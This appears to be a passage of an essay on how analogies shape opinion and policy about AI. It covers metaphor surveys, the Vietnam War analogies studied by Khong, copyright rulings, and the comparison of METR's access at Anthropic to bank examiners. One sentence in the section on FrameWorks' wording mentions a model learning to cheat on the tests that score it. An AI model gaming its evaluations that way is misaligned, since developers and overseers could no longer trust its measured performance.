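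During the study, people increasingly compared AI to a human, such as a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. The researchers also used software to score how warm and how competent each description made AI sound. Warmth scores rose by 41% and competence scores fell by 8%.

These metaphors help predict how much people trust AI. Together, age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and the scores for warmth, competence and human likeness raised that to 21%. The same additions raised the figure for willingness to use AI from 10% to 18%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

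Someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief, so these figures can't show that the metaphor caused the distrust. A good or bad experience with a chatbot could also affect both the metaphor people choose and how much they trust AI. And a description such as "a wise old friend" partly expresses trust, so we would expect people who use it to report more trust.

The study is still useful to anyone designing an experiment. A new analogy competes with the one a reader already has, and it may work differently on someone who thinks of AI as a calculator than on someone who thinks of it as a friend. Researchers can ask participants to complete the same sentence before they read anything, then compare the groups.

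### What the experiments establish

The best-supported finding is that reading a short message can slightly change the answers people give immediately afterward. On AI, the measured effects range from nothing to a few percentage points or a small fraction of the usual spread of opinion. People respond more to messages about threats to jobs and children than to messages about extinction, and more to a single victim than to statistics.

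The evidence that the comparison itself persuades people is weaker. On average, metaphors persuade slightly better than literal language, but the most famous example is disputed. None of the studies of AI danger compared the same message with and without an analogy. The Delft researchers did add analogies to plain explanations of an AI's advice. This didn't help people use the advice better, but those experiments weren't about opinions.

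None of these studies reported following up with participants weeks later. Campaigners want opinions that last until the next election, so a 4% change that disappears within days would be of little use to them.

### A clean test

A clean test would give everyone the same facts and vary only the comparison. The claim that training may not give an AI the goal its developers intended is a good subject, because advocates have already supplied rival comparisons. Evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar, suggests that developers will fail. Dog breeding suggests that they can mostly succeed. Researchers could assign people at random to four groups:

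| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| A | A text of the same length on another subject |
| B | The facts about AI training, with a plain restatement |
| C | The same facts, with the comparison to evolution |
| D | The same facts, with the comparison to dog breeding |

The difference between groups A and B is the effect of the facts. Comparing C and D with B gives the effect of each analogy, and comparing C with D shows how much the choice of analogy matters. The restatement in group B keeps the texts equally long, so that groups C and D don't do better just because they spent more time on the subject. The researchers should write several versions of each text, since a single version might succeed or fail because of an unrelated phrase.

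All participants would then answer questions about how likely the problem is and which policies they support, and take a short comprehension test. The test would include at least one question that someone relying only on the analogy would get wrong. For the evolution analogy, that question might be whether developers can check a model's behavior during training and correct it. Developers can do this, although nobody did it for early humans. A month later, participants would answer the same questions again and complete the sentence "AI is like..." to show whether they still used the comparison.

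The test would need a lot of people. By a common rule of thumb, the number needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the size of the effect, measured as in the study by Bingaman and colleagues. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For their d of 0.17, each group needs about 550 people. But that was the gap between a hopeful message and a frightening one, and an analogy added to the same facts will probably have a smaller effect. For a d of 0.1, each group needs 1,600 people, or 6,400 in all, plus extra to replace those who don't return after a month. That is expensive but feasible, since FrameWorks surveyed 7,867 people and divided them among many more groups.

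Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish which question will provide the main result, so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterward. If group C became more worried than group B and the comprehension test showed that it understood training better, the comparison with evolution would have worked as an explanation. If group C became more worried but understood training no better, the comparison would have persuaded its members without explaining anything.

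## How comparisons mislead decisions and how to limit the harm

The best-known study of how analogies affect a government decision is about the Vietnam War. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson could withdraw from South Vietnam, carry on with the forces already there or send a large army. He could also go further by calling up the reserves and bombing North Vietnam much more heavily. Johnson sent the army but didn't call up the reserves. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to explain that choice. Three past cases mattered most:

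| Past case | Lesson that officials took from it | Effect on the options |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938, where Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia | Giving in to an aggressor leads to a bigger war | Withdrawal looked dangerous and shameful |
| Korea, 1950–53 | American troops can save the south of a divided country, but pushing too far brings China into the war | A ground war looked winnable, and the heaviest attacks on the North looked reckless |
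| Dien Bien Phu, 1954, where Vietnamese communists defeated the French | A Western army can lose in Vietnam | Withdrawal looked sensible, but few officials accepted the comparison |

### Reasons or excuses

Leaders sometimes choose a policy first and then look for a historical lesson to sell it, as E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* points out. Khong checked for this in two ways. He looked at what officials said in private, where they would have little use for a mere slogan, and found the same analogies. He also asked whether the analogies could explain the particular option Johnson chose. A general wish to contain communism would fit any of the military options, but the lessons of Korea fit a large ground force with limits on attacks against the North.

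Neither check is conclusive. Officials try to persuade one another in secret meetings too, and some historians think Johnson left the reserves at home mainly to protect his domestic programs in Congress. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself while deciding: "To give in = another Munich." The note is better evidence because he had no audience for it.

### Why objections made so little difference

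In October 1964, George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, listed ways in which the analogy between Korea and Vietnam failed. The United Nations and dozens of countries had backed the war in Korea. South Korea had a stable government, while South Vietnam's kept falling to coups. The Korean War began when an army crossed the border, but the enemy in South Vietnam was mostly insurgents already there. Most of Ball's colleagues kept using the analogy.

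Khong explains this with research on how people process information. Once people have a past case in mind, they use it to interpret ambiguous reports and fill in what they don't know, so its differences from the present case seem minor. Experience probably made the comparison with Korea especially hard to give up. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been in charge of East Asian affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began.

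Officials were much stricter with the analogy they disliked. When Ball compared the American position with France's, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memo listing differences, including that France had been a colonial power and its public was divided. These differences were real, as were those Ball had found in the comparison with Korea.

The Munich analogy was even harder to refute because it depends on what would have happened if Britain had stood firm in 1938. Khong points out that nobody knows whether Hitler would have backed down. It is therefore hard to show that the analogy meets Bartha's first requirement, a link that holds in the source case, and people who use it can assume whatever outcome suits them. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly told him that Vietnam wasn't another Munich, but didn't persuade him.

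Khong writes that historical analogies have generally misled policymakers, and recommends judging a crisis by its facts, clear strategic principles and international law. His judgment of analogies may be too harsh, because scholars study disasters more than crises that ended quietly. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. The comparison helped turn the president's advisers toward a naval blockade, and the crisis ended without a war.

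People can also draw opposite lessons from the same case. An essay on AI metaphors from the Rockefeller Foundation presents the Korean War as a quagmire and a reason not to fight in Vietnam, whereas Khong found that officials used it to argue for intervention. Saying "this is another Korea" isn't an argument unless the speaker specifies which part of the Korean War they mean.

### From metaphor to institution

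A comparison is harder to abandon once people have built laws or organizations around it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof noticed that the early names for the internet suggested very different things. A "World Wide Web" sounds like something that grew by itself and nobody can regulate. An "Information Superhighway" sounds like infrastructure that the government pays for and polices. "Cyberspace" could suggest a new frontier or one more territory for the state to control.

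In LawAI's survey of AI metaphors, Matthijs Maas recounts that the US military compared cyberspace to territory, treating it for more than a decade as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and outer space. By his account, this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command and influenced how lawyers apply international law to cyberattacks. The comparison can't have caused all this alone, since foreign governments were breaking into American networks and the military would have wanted a role anyway. But comparing cyberspace to territory is a doubtful guide to defending networks that mostly belong to private companies.

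Judges faced a similar choice in the mid-2000s, when people sued search engines over what they left out. American courts tended to compare a search engine with a newspaper editorial. This favored the search companies, because the US Constitution protects an editor's decision about what to print. But the comparison leaves out an important difference in that a reader who dislikes one newspaper can buy another, while a business that disappears from the dominant search engine may lose most of its customers.

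Maas notes that social media platforms resist being called "media companies" and prefer "technology companies", because the label helps determine which rules apply to them.

### Collages, inspectors and schoolchildren

Copyright suits over AI have produced several rival comparisons. Artists who sued the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures they learned from. Others replied that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture and keeps only the measurements. A model that contains copies may infringe copyright just by existing, while training one that contains only measurements may be lawful.

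A rough calculation rules out the strongest version of the collage analogy. An early Stable Diffusion model took up about 4 gigabytes and was trained on roughly 2 billion images. That leaves about 2 bytes per image, when even a thumbnail needs thousands. But in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the model to reproduce about a hundred of its training images almost exactly, mostly ones that appeared many times in the data. The inspector analogy fails for those images, so neither analogy describes the whole model.

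Courts have also reached different answers on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled against the photo agency Getty Images, finding that Stable Diffusion isn't an infringing copy because it doesn't store the pictures. A week later a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorized. The two courts applied different laws to different models, and higher courts can overturn either ruling.

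In June 2025 the American judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, meaning copying that the law allows without permission. He compared the authors' worry about competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same federal court, rejected that comparison in a case against Meta. He reasoned that a model, unlike a child who learns to write, could help one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models were harming their sales.

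Chhabria's objection is a good example of a relevant breaking point because it concerns the effect on the market for books, which the law requires judges to consider. Judges could use sales data to see whether AI-written books are displacing human ones, instead of relying on the comparison between a model and a child.

### Bank examiners at an AI company

A comparison can also make a new arrangement sound more familiar than it is. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and cited banking as a precedent. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any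 outsider does. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic makes the same argument about itself but admits that the parallel isn't perfect.

| | American bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Regulators can stop a line of business, limit growth, force out managers or close the bank | None |
| Who chooses them | The government | Anthropic |
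| Who pays them | Often the banks, through compulsory fees | Donors |
| What they can see | Internal systems and staff | About as much as Anthropic's own risk teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| What they can publish | Very little, since examination reports are confidential | Findings on risks, incidents and company practices, with some redactions |

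The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on power. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar, told CNBC she didn't know what examiners without enforcement powers would be for. She said that if a company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks a lot like an internal compliance department. She also conceded that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks. So even an exact copy of bank supervision would be only partly reassuring.

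METR can warn people about a model but has no power to stop its release. Anthropic has proposed a law that would give the government some of that power. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the company wants the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. Mowshowitz, who reproduces Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects to the bill for other reasons, including that it would override some state laws.

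METR's independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The post also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and says such ties could disqualify an accountant from an audit. Money seems to be a smaller problem. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

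The team is also small, with six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says the bank analogy works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and have had their practices examined for decades.

METR can publish its findings more freely than a bank examiner can. American regulators publish formal enforcement orders but keep routine examination reports secret. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can demand only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anyone who took the bank comparison literally would overestimate METR's power and underestimate how openly it can report.

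Two METR reports from November 2026 give some idea of what outsiders might learn. They come from a separate project, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help other developers speed up.

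METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has given people reason to believe that a serious disagreement with METR would probably become public. But the word "examiner" would lead most people to expect somebody with authority to step in, and Anthropic hasn't justified that expectation. Outsiders may also have to trust METR about much of the evidence. The narrower redaction rules announced in October could improve that, but the November reports aren't a test of those rules.

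### Choosing words for their effect

Anthropic's comparison at least comes with a description of the arrangement, so readers can check the comparison against it. People who hear a short campaign message usually can't, so campaigners' choice of words matters more.

The FrameWorks Institute recommends telling people that AI is a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data and "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". One of its reasons is that the wording calms people. Focus group participants who had said that AI might one day take over society seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious. FrameWorks wants such fears in the background so that people will think about biased data and what to do about it. It admits that the definition leaves out technical detail and might make AI seem objective and free of errors.

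The definition probably corrects some false beliefs, such as that AI runs without human involvement. But it also reassures readers who infer that people can't lose control of AI because it has no feelings. That inference is bad, whether or not their worry was justified. A program doesn't need to be conscious to do something its developers didn't want, as when a model learns to cheat on the tests that score it. FrameWorks could check whether readers make this inference by asking them if a program without awareness can act against its developers' wishes.

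Other groups test messages to find out which ones cause alarm or make people act. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objects to this in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. Ng strongly disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction, but he respects them. He is concerned about organizations that survey the public for "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He describes a British study in which warnings about extinction largely failed, while messages about environmental damage and AI in warfare did better. Ng expects a flood of such messages, and says he considers whether a group holds a consistent position or changes it to whatever will sway the public.

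It is fair to ask campaigners to be consistent. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs may mislead people about the campaign's purpose, even if everything they come to believe about jobs is true. They might then support retraining programs that do nothing to prevent extinction. But a group can also have several sincere concerns and start with the one its audience shares.

Ng makes his own persuasive comparison between AI and nuclear power. He writes that oil companies spent years spreading fear of nuclear power, and that the resulting shortage of plants led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. He implies that exaggerated fear of AI will also cause deaths. But nuclear power would have replaced fuels that were already killing people in known numbers, while most of the benefits of faster AI development are still forecasts. High building costs and the Chernobyl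 accident also held nuclear power back, so a reader who knows only Ng's version will blame too much on propaganda.

Advocates on every side can reply that no wording is neutral. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, argues that the language people use about AI never merely describes it. Even dry definitions influence what people focus on. Maas cites research finding that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers tend to define it by its likeness to human performance. The policymakers' definition might lead policy to focus on future threats. FrameWorks used a technical definition, which drew its focus groups' attention away from those threats.

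The reply is correct, but some wordings are still better than others. Two descriptions can both be selective while only one leads most readers to a false conclusion, and a comprehension test can show which. Campaigners can also tell a second group of readers where the comparison fails. If support drops sharply in that group, the message depended on a misunderstanding. FrameWorks surveyed people on whether AI is biased, so it was at least measuring beliefs. A group that measures only alarm or willingness to sign a petition can't know whether it is informing anyone.

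### Safeguards

Ball wrote down where the Korean analogy failed and lost the argument anyway. Stating what a comparison gets right and where it fails therefore helps only if the people relying on it have to answer each difference, preferably in writing. Neustadt and May's lists of likenesses and differences are a convenient format, but the evidence for them comes from case studies, not controlled trials. People may also forget the differences, as the medical students whom Spiro and colleagues studied remembered analogies but forgot the warnings. Putting the limit in the conclusion itself may work better. For example, "METR can warn the public but can't stop a release" is harder to misremember than "METR is like a bank examiner, with some differences."

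A second comparison makes it easier to notice the assumptions behind the first. The Rockefeller Foundation's essay contrasts proposals for "an FDA for AI" and "an MPAA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration is a government agency that approves drugs before anyone can sell them, while the Motion Picture Association of America is an industry body that rates its own members' films. Considering both raises the question of who should decide whether an AI product is safe. According to the essay, both comparisons also obscure the fact that AI isn't a single industry.

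Using more than one comparison is the safeguard with the most experimental support. In the tumor experiments and in Green and Armstrong's forecasting study, people who had two or more cases tended to do better than people who had one. This evidence is indirect, because neither finding comes from a real policy decision. Johnson's advisers had a rival comparison in Dien Bien Phu, but each side defended its own comparison. Asking the same person to make the best case for both might have worked better.

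An organization can separate exploration from persuasion mostly by keeping records. It can note when a comparison first came up and what it was supposed to help decide. If the comparison appears only after the decision, in a speech or a press release, it played no part in the reasoning, and others can treat it as advocacy. Khong had to reconstruct when and how comparisons were used from archives decades later. Keeping these records takes little effort, but the practice is based on common sense and hasn't been tested.

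A review date can limit the damage from comparisons and definitions that go out of date, though it hasn't been properly tested as a remedy for bad analogies. Maas gives the example of American export controls from the 1990s, which set fixed thresholds for "high-performance computers" even though computers were improving rapidly. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send them through space without technically putting them in orbit. Review dates work best when certain events also trigger a review. The bank comparison, for instance, would need another look if Congress gave evaluators' findings legal force.

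The last safeguard is to drop the analogy when direct evidence exists. In the Delft study of skin photographs, which tested part of this advice, adding an analogy to a clear sentence removed most of the sentence's benefit. The evidence has to answer the question in dispute, however. American officials in Vietnam collected huge amounts of data, including counts of enemy dead, and these figures made the war look more winnable than it was. A legislator who wants to know how well METR can check Anthropic doesn't need a comparison to a bank, because direct answers are available. The legislator should ask who can stop a release, who can dismiss the evaluators and how much of their evidence the company removed.
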